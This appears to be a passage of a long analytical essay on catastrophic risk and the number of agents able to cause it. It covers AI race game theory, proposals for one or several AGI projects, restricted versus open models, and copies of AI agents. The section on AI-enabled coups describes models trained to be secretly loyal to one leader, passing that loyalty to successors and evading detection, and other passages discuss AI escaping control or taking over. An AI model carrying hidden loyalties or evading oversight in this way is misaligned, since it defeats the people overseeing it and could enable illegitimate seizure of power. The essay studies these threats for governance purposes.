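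*How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, discusses why most parents don't just pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Parents can also consider disease risks, so the average IQ gain in practice will be lower than the formula suggests.

If embryo selection raised the IQ of 1% of children by seven points each, their generation's average would rise by 0.07 points, too little to noticeably affect accidents. But the number of people in that generation with an IQ above 160 would grow by 5 to 6%. Embryo selection would therefore increase the number of exceptionally capable people, some of whom might design defences and some weapons, well before it made the typical person more careful.

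### Pausing AI to wait for cleverer people

That small group of exceptional people interests some researchers who worry about AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* describes Yudkowsky's proposal to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. Meanwhile, enhanced humans would try to solve alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The plan combines Turchin's two strategies. The delay would reduce the number of agents able to build the dangerous system, and enhancement would improve the people who eventually built it.

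The obvious objection is that intelligence amplification would take too long. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post that promotes research on it, points out that an enhanced child born today would not be a working researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen agrees in his reply that a pause must come first, but guesses that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 might still lower existential risk by around a percentage point. Treating adults would avoid the wait, but no known treatment greatly raises an adult's intelligence.

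A pause of 40 years would need extraordinary discipline. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer than that, but some new states have still got the bomb. If one unaligned AGI could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, a single breach of a pause could be enough.

Enhanced people might also choose to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen hopes that they would see the danger more clearly, and that millions of geniuses curing diseases would weaken the case for taking the risk. But he acknowledges in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that money and status already draw many clever people into AI development despite years of warnings. He also distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs only ordinary computers. Governments can find and regulate data centres much more easily than they can regulate thinking. A pause would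 therefore mostly stop Red research, while enhancement would speed up Blue research most.

The plan also could not easily limit enhancement to trustworthy people. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use it, because he considers restricting access largely unworkable and ethically fraught. That makes it harder to ensure that the people who gain intelligence are above Aird and Shovelain's threshold of benevolence.

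Another commenter on the same post estimated that about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145, and later reduced this to several million. Almost none of them work on the risks of AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic judgement, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. Benson-Tilsen replied that such judgement probably requires both intelligence and other, unknown traits, and that people with those traits would still achieve more with a higher IQ.

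He compares the danger to a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. If he is right, the benefit depends on how many enhanced people also have the other traits, and parents cannot select for traits that nobody can measure. Companies can offer parents a score for IQ because psychologists have tested it for more than a century, but there is no comparable test for wisdom.

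## A model of an AI race: the number of rivals and what they know

Moral drugs and embryo selection are attempts to lower p by changing the agent. But p also depends on the agent's rivals, because an agent that is careful when it works alone may be reckless when it has competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect for teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

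### How the race works

Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. Only the team with the highest score builds an AI, so only its precautions affect the risk. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

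The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking enough risk, but if μ is 8, taking fewer precautions rarely changes who wins.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

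The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one where no team knows any capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous by ε, but that costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

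s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%.

The risk is higher with five teams than with two only because each team takes less care over safety. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its AI dangerous than a team with a one-in-two chance, and it gains just as much from being faster. The three additional teams don't create more chances of an accident, since only one team ever builds the AI.

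### Two teams and five teams

The model has two other versions. In one, each team knows only its own capability ("private" information), and in the other, each team knows every team's capability ("public" information). The table gives the risk of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Weight of capability (μ) | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
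| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a level of safety proportional to that capability, up to full safety. The most capable team still wins, but if even that team is weak, it has taken large risks to win.

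With public information, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin over the second team. If the leader's safety is s and its margin is Δ, the second team could overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. The second team would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to keep its safety at or below Δ/e. A leader with a close rival therefore takes almost no precautions, however capable it is. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer together (the average margin is μ/3 with two teams and μ/6 with five), so the risk rises.

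More teams don't always make the race more dangerous. In the private case at μ = 8, five teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. This reversal occurs only when μ is above about 7.3 at maximum enmity, or above about 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and his co-authors think that splitting teams up on purpose would help only in very specific situations.

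The paper's summary that more knowledge means more danger is also a little too strong. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. If the teams know nothing, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk completely. Lower enmity makes the race safer under all three information conditions, unless the risk is already zero.

### Adding luck and time

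In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research also depends on luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to a model of a race between two states. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

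Luck also changes the effect of information. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state that sacrifices a tenth of its safety against an otherwise equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. In less decisive races, public information is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind tends to give up, while one that only suspects it is behind may gamble. One historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The historical cases fit the model reasonably well, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers picked them to illustrate it.

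In both models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. But companies can watch each other and respond, which gives information another use. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

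If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safer pace without government intervention. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. So although knowing a rival's position can tempt a team to cut corners in a single contest, it also makes cheating on a slowdown less profitable in a long one.

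### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

The 2013 model's warning about too much information concerns only information about who is ahead. It doesn't apply to research on the danger itself, because the teams in the model already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. If companies underestimate that danger, finding out the truth should make them more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use the technology early unless it catches up.

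People may respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

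Players with a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those with 60%. Players chose it more often when they were behind, and after their opponent had chosen it. The researchers had not planned the analysis of position in advance, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. But the experiment is some evidence that warnings about danger may not be enough to slow a company that sees a rival pulling ahead.

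### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Supporters of racing to AGI often describe the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a version in which each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, even though both states would prefer neither racing to both racing.

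Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs are wrong. A state that races and wins may still lose control of its AI, or a small group may seize it and use it to rule. A rival that fears domination might also start a war before the AI is finished. They also doubt that being first would let a state dominate the others. If racing alone is worth less than 3, a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does.

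A rival that races anyway is still a problem, since 2 is better than 0. They accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. The argument is strongest for a state deciding whether to start a race, and weaker once both states have invested heavily and neither can check what the other is doing.

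*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for a selfish state to pause. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Racing makes a state faster, but if that state wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control. The researchers base this figure loosely on surveys of experts. They measure the harm from losing control, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

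Each state has two thresholds. Above the lower one it will pause if its rival does, and above the higher one it will pause even if its rival races. The table gives both thresholds for equally capable states, calculated with the paper's formulas. The last row is an added example in which racing is just as fast but less dangerous.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
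|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little luck | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same with twice as much luck | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Losing is only 70% as bad | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| First case, but a 5% chance of disaster | C above 6.8 | C above 32 |

Between the two thresholds, both pausing and both racing are stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning a race is good, and on that view both states should pause. But the decision also depends heavily on how likely leaders think a disaster is, as the last row shows. A government that thinks the chance is 5% may race when one that thinks it is 15% would pause.

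A large gap between the states creates a different problem. A state that leads by twice the advantage that racing gives will pause whatever C is, because it will probably win anyway. But in the first case in the table, its rival will keep racing unless C is above about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But polls are weak evidence about the few leaders who would decide, and a pause also requires a way to check that the other side has stopped.

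### Do AI companies behave like this?

The 2013 model has a single winner. In 2026 several companies sell leading AI models, and coming first with one model hasn't ended the competition. A model could still be powerful enough to end it, but until then more than one company can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. That version was more dangerous, because each side bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness.

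The model also fixes the number of teams, although real companies can enter the race, give up or merge. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most states never tried to build a nuclear weapon, which a model with a fixed list of competitors can't explain.

The assumption that safety work slows development is partly right, because researchers and computers assigned to safety are not available to make a model more capable. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, safety researchers may need advanced models to study, and those models may help with the research. To the extent that this is true, slowing development also delays safety work.

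In 2026, companies' knowledge of their rivals is between the private and public cases. Anyone can test a rival's released models, but companies often keep their best internal models secret.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. These calls are consistent with the model. When μ and e are 1, two equal teams that know nothing each expect a payoff of 0.25, but each would expect 0.5 if both kept full safety. Teams that race would therefore welcome a rule that bound everyone, so a company's support for one doesn't show that it would slow down alone.

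On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The economist Li Gan models the accord in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the accord sets no limit on speed, though the audits could still lower the risk.

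### How rivals change p

Gan's model also separates the effect of having more companies from the effect of each one going faster. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It gets the full benefit of being early but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe at one company ruins them all. Gan keeps the total danger at any given speed the same however many companies there are, so the differences in the table come only from how fast each one chooses to go.

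| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the most dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% for three companies is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of competition so that three companies would spend 50%. The other rows depend on those choices, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

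Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. Splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Competition can also make companies more cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may delay releasing an AI to learn from their rivals' experiments. In another version of Gan's model, each new company adds its own fixed amount of danger. Companies may then race less hard as their number grows, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The total risk still rises as the number of companies grows from one to five, because the added danger outweighs the extra caution.

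p therefore depends on N. If p rises in proportion to N, halving the number of agents cuts a small risk by three quarters instead of half. If p falls as N rises, as Waltz believed of nuclear states, reducing the number of agents increases the risk only when the rise in p outweighs the fall in N.

Rivalry also weakens attempts to improve the agents. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if Gan's three companies kept to the same speed. But they would race faster, so it would fall only to 66%. Restraint by one company has a limited effect too. If one of the three almost stopped its capability research, the others would slow down somewhat and the risk would fall to 57%, compared with 6% if all three had to do the same.

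Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its discoveries about capability immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But publication would also give those discoveries to anyone else able to use them, including foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publication could lower p among the companies already racing while raising N.

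## One AI project or several

If competition makes AI developers less careful, as it does in most of the race models, governments could reduce the number of developers. In this debate a holder is usually a "project", an organization that builds or controls one of the most capable AI systems. Having fewer projects also means that fewer people decide what those systems do, and much of the disagreement is about whether that would make the world safer.

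### Who would build it and who would be in charge

One proposal is a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, 2025). To succeed, such a project would probably have to absorb friendly AI developers and block hostile ones, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The United States would then have one leading project instead of several, while China's projects would remain. Power would pass from the companies' chief executives to the president and whoever ran the project.

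The idea has very different supporters. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026) thinks oligarchs should not own AI, which he considers a weapon of mass destruction. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that a government project might be a better way to build AGI but doesn't seem very likely. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also doubts that democracies will seize the companies, but argues that governments are already gaining control through subsidies, shareholdings and vetoes. Such control gives a government influence over every project without reducing the number of projects.

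Several countries could instead build AI together. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies, which would cut the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. The members would have strong leverage over everyone else because the most advanced AI needs advanced chips, and many steps in making those chips can each be done by only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

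*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change the world, explores wider versions in which governments would share control. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, as a precedent. Intelsat began under temporary agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States, and after five years the members started negotiating permanent agreements. An AI project could begin the same way, though its strongest member might see little reason to renegotiate once it had a superintelligence.

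A treaty could forbid everyone to build such a system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power.

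There would be no superintelligences as long as the treaty held. Under the draft, an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China would enforce it. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but consider it smaller than the risk on the present course. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

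Some legislators want a ban too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). A British bill would require the government to seek an international ban, according to *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Andrea Miotti, who supports the bill. But President Trump told the United Nations the same month that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Twenty-two leaders appealed for the UN to explore a body that could set and verify standards for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Distrust between the two strongest powers of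 its day also defeated the Baruch Plan.

The most modest proposal doesn't change the number of projects but restricts who can use a model's dangerous capabilities. The developer then decides whom to trust with them, unless a government overrules it.

### The case for one project

A project without rivals can spend longer on safety because nobody will overtake it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts this but argues that merging the American projects probably would not reduce racing much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, since companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and customers may prefer safer products.

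Merging the American projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and therefore time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to delay the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

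If there were fewer AI projects, there would be fewer models to steal. A trained model consists of a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four companies independently has a 10% chance per year of losing its weights. The chance that at least one does is 34%, and one theft is enough to give another group a model. Merging the companies would therefore reduce the risk of theft only if the merged project's yearly chance of losing its weights were below 34%. It could afford better security, but it would also attract more determined thieves. Forethought doesn't know which effect would be larger.

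A single project would also be easier to inspect, and an order to stop would apply to everyone at once. This is an advantage if the people giving the orders are careful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a project without enough caution or security could do more damage to national security than the present arrangement.

### Does one bad project spoil the rest?

Forethought also posted its analysis on LessWrong as *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, where a commenter made a separate argument for centralization. The commenter compared each new AGI to a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, so more projects make it more likely that at least one AI will be misaligned. The commenter also thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders, so a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one may not be much protection.

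One of the analysis's authors replied that it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". A single responsible company could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. The author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

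The next table shows how much the chance of avoiding disaster depends on who is right. The figures are illustrative and are for the case where projects succeed or fail independently.

| Chance that a project's AI is safe | One project | Five projects, if one unsafe AI is enough for disaster | Five projects, if one safe AI is enough to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

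The actual risk is probably somewhere between the last two columns, because when some of the five AIs are safe and others are not, the safe ones might prevent disaster only part of the time. Five projects are better than one if the safe AIs succeed in more than about 43% of such cases in the first row, or more than 76% in the second. More reliable developers strengthen the case for having only one project, because each additional project has fewer failures to correct and can still go wrong itself.

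Here too, it is doubtful that the projects' outcomes are independent. If all five companies use the same training methods, they may all succeed or all fail, and the number of projects then makes little difference. Adding a project that tried a different method would give more protection than adding one that copied the leading project.

The commenter also doubted that a successful company would share its solution, because that would give its competitors valuable secrets. The author thought that one good project would be enough for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. This concession is large because plans for a single project are mostly about AI of that kind.

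They also disagreed about what counts as centralization. The commenter included strict government control over who may train which models, but the author did not, because the companies would still be separate centres of power.

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power it would give a few people, but Forethought is very unsure about this. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept everything Forethought says about power and still prefer one project.

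Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in more detail in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace these people would remove that protection. A head of state could equip the army with robots that obey only one person. The head of an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them and to pass that loyalty on to its successors, including those the armed forces eventually use. A few insiders could also keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack military equipment. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

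The report illustrates this with a fictional American project, launched in 2030, whose director replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organization can detect the secret loyalties in its models, and his robots eventually surround the White House. Rivals with similar technology would have had the skill to find those loyalties and a reason to look.

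A commenter questioned whether preventing coups would make the future better. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover is 20% and a coup would rule it out, the expected value of the future is 90% with the coup and 80% without. Another participant replied that people attempting a coup would have to trust AI with enormous power, which would make an AI takeover easier. If the AI then handed the power back to them, it was probably well aligned, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway and the coup would have ruined a good future without preventing a disaster.

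Other commenters found problems that having fewer projects would not solve. Hackers could impersonate a member of a small trusted group, so there might be more holders than the official number. Leaders who feared a coup might also put their own allies in charge of AI companies.

MacAskill extends the worry to countries, because even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needed people's labour. If AI progressed fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become the world's government in practice, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also raises. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AI followed, and the AI might be doing almost all of the world's work. MacAskill therefore prefers plans in which the leader is a country with power spread across several companies, a coalition of democracies that balance each other, or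 a fully global project.

A merged project could also be limited to training and testing the basic model, which many private companies would then adapt and sell. That would prevent some of the concentration of power, but only while the project kept sharing the model. As a monopoly, it could stop sharing if its leaders changed their policy, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its best products to survive.

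### Why character matters more with fewer holders

Suppose that one leader in twenty would use a superintelligence to take power permanently. With a single project and no other checks, the risk is 5%. With five projects, the risk depends on whether the others can stop an attempt. If a takeover requires at least three of the five leaders to be willing, the risk is about 0.1%. If any one of them could succeed alone, it is 23%. Several projects therefore protect against bad leaders only if the projects are matched closely enough to restrain each other.

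If there is only one project, nearly everything depends on the person in charge. But carefully examining one person is much easier than examining everyone who might misuse a common technology. MacAskill wants the people who run AI projects to be cooperative, humble and emotionally stable, and expects their character to affect many later decisions.

Ambitious people with the opposite traits may be the most eager for the job. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) are concerned with leaders who score very high on at least some of four traits: manipulativeness (Machiavellianism), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They argue that such people are more likely to rise to power, take reckless risks and carry out threats. If such a person led an AI project, they might ignore warning signs or use a perfectly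 obedient AI to rule forever.

Althaus and Baumann describe much of their evidence as fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who caused disasters, and political instability or extremist ideology might explain the disasters better than personality does. The strongest reason to think personality matters is that some rulers with nearly unlimited power, such as Marcus Aurelius, governed fairly well.

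One proposal is to develop tests that candidates for very powerful positions could not easily cheat. Questionnaires are no use, because a clever manipulator will lie. Former colleagues might know better, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans could someday show whether a person enjoys others' pain or is not distressed by it. But researchers would need examples of malevolent people to develop such a scan. The ones they can identify are mostly impulsive criminals who got caught, while the most dangerous people have enough self-control to avoid both prison and a diagnosis.

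Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would reject 140 people, 95 of them innocent, and reduce the malevolent share of the remaining candidates from 5% to 0.6%. If the malevolent candidates were good at cheating and the test caught only 30% of them, that share would be 3.9%. Rejecting innocent people may be acceptable when there are plenty of other candidates. It would be much worse if the results became public and branded them as psychopaths, and a government could use such a test to discredit its opponents. Testing for traits that people cannot change could also be unfair discrimination.

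Companies and parties may not want the test either, since a ruthless leader can be useful to them. But Althaus and Baumann point out that governments already question the friends and former spouses of people who apply for top-secret clearance. They also recommend protections that don't depend on judging a candidate's character, such as democracy and the separation of powers. The 2025 work on coups goes further and recommends audits and limits on access that would apply to every leader, including those who had passed a test.

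### Restricted and open models in 2026

AI companies already limit access to dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Hindustan Times' *AI wars* describes how this gave other organizations time to repair weaknesses the model had exposed. After Anthropic released a limited version called Fable 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and Anthropic disabled both models.

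Anthropic limited how many people had Mythos, the stronger model, and gave everyone else Fable 5, which had less potential for misuse. But once the government intervened, Anthropic no longer decided alone whom to trust with access.

Restrictions of this kind don't work for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run or modify such a model, and the developer can't take it back. A developer could try to make the model safer by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. But hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which no company wants to remove, and users could train the model further on the missing material.

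If an open model with similar abilities follows within months, restricting the first one mostly delays wide access. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new capability would let 100,000 people cause a catastrophe, that each has a one in a million chance of doing so per year, and that restricting access reduces their number to 1,000. The next table shows the expected number of catastrophes over five years.

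| Policy | Expected catastrophes in five years |
|---|---|
| Open from the start | 0.50 |
| Restricted for all five years | 0.005 |
| Restricted, with an equal open model after six months | 0.45 |
| The same, but defenders use the six months to halve the later danger | 0.23 |

A six-month restriction reduces the danger by only about a tenth unless defenders use the time well. They did with Mythos, because software companies can repair many flaws within weeks. Developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer, so the same delay would help less against an engineered virus.

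Very strict limits could encourage people to use less safe models. *AI wars* notes that large American companies are already turning to Chinese open-weight models, partly to save money and partly to keep their data from the big American AI companies. A developer can watch for misuse of a model only when it runs on the developer's own computers, not when other people run a copy on theirs.

### Would a superintelligence be the last agent?

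Turchin expected dangerous technology to spread to more and more agents until a single superintelligent AI was the only agent left. But a new superintelligence is at first just one more agent with dangerous technology. To become the only one, it or whoever controls it would have to take that technology away from everyone else.

That could happen if one AI improved itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. In 2026 several companies have models of similar strength, and the best open models are only months behind, so there is no sign yet of a single winner. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if progress became much faster. Governments could make a single winner less likely. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests, for example, requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its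 best one. Merging the projects would make Turchin's outcome more likely, because it would remove the rivals best able to keep up.

John Sotos, whose model of civilization's lifetime uses the same formula as Torres's example, doubts that one more agent would matter much. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, considers a world where 3,000 biologists could each end civilization, with a one in a million chance per year. The median survival is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is as dangerous as one biologist shortens it by

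0.69 / (N × (N + 1) × p) years

which is 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the loss is less than seven hours.

Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, since one might be far more dangerous than a biologist. He treats this as equivalent to adding 50,000 biologists, and says that a world with that many more biologists is likelier than such an AI and would arrive sooner. He doesn't calculate how the AI would change the median, but this can be done with his formula.

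| People able to end civilization | Median survival without the AI | With an AI at 5% per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.0 years |

In Sotos's example of 3,000 people, most of the danger comes from the AI. The AI adds little only if people have already made civilization's prospects terrible. The 180,000 are the genetics researchers he counted earlier, and few if any of them could end civilization today. If the number of people who could is closer to ten, almost all of the risk in this calculation comes from the AI.

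Sotos also counts the collapse of civilization and human extinction as the same outcome. Survivors of a plague might rebuild, but an AI that had taken control could prevent any survivors from rebuilding. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that humanity could probably survive people misusing AI but not a permanent loss of control to it.

Sotos is more convincing about what to do first. Software much less capable than a superintelligence can already help people design microbes, so it could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe before a superintelligence exists. Securing laboratories and weapons would protect against those people and against an AI that needed the same tools. A superintelligence might invent new tools, but Sotos notes that even a brilliant plan could require billions of doses of a virus, and making them would take time, giving people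 a chance to intervene.

His formula also covers the case in which Turchin is right and the AI disarms everyone else. If the AI still had a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, removing all 3,000 biologists would extend median survival by less than a year, from 12.8 to 13.5 years.

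## AI agents: training for good conduct and deployment in large numbers

AI agents are AI models that plan and use tools with little human direction. They are the only agents whose values people can train directly and whose number people can change at will. A company can retrain a model and replace the old version everywhere it runs, and it can start or stop thousands of copies. Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that would be impractical with people, such as showing thousands of agents a colleague's misconduct to see how many imitate it.

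### What counts as one agent

All copies of a model have the same weights, so it is unclear whether 10,000 copies count as 10,000 agents or one. Their behavior differs because they get different tasks and their outputs are partly random. But they share whatever flaws and virtues they got from training, so their behavior is correlated.

Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something disastrous. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If the danger comes entirely from a flaw that either every copy has or none has, the chance is 0.01%, but if it happens, all 10,000 copies do something disastrous.

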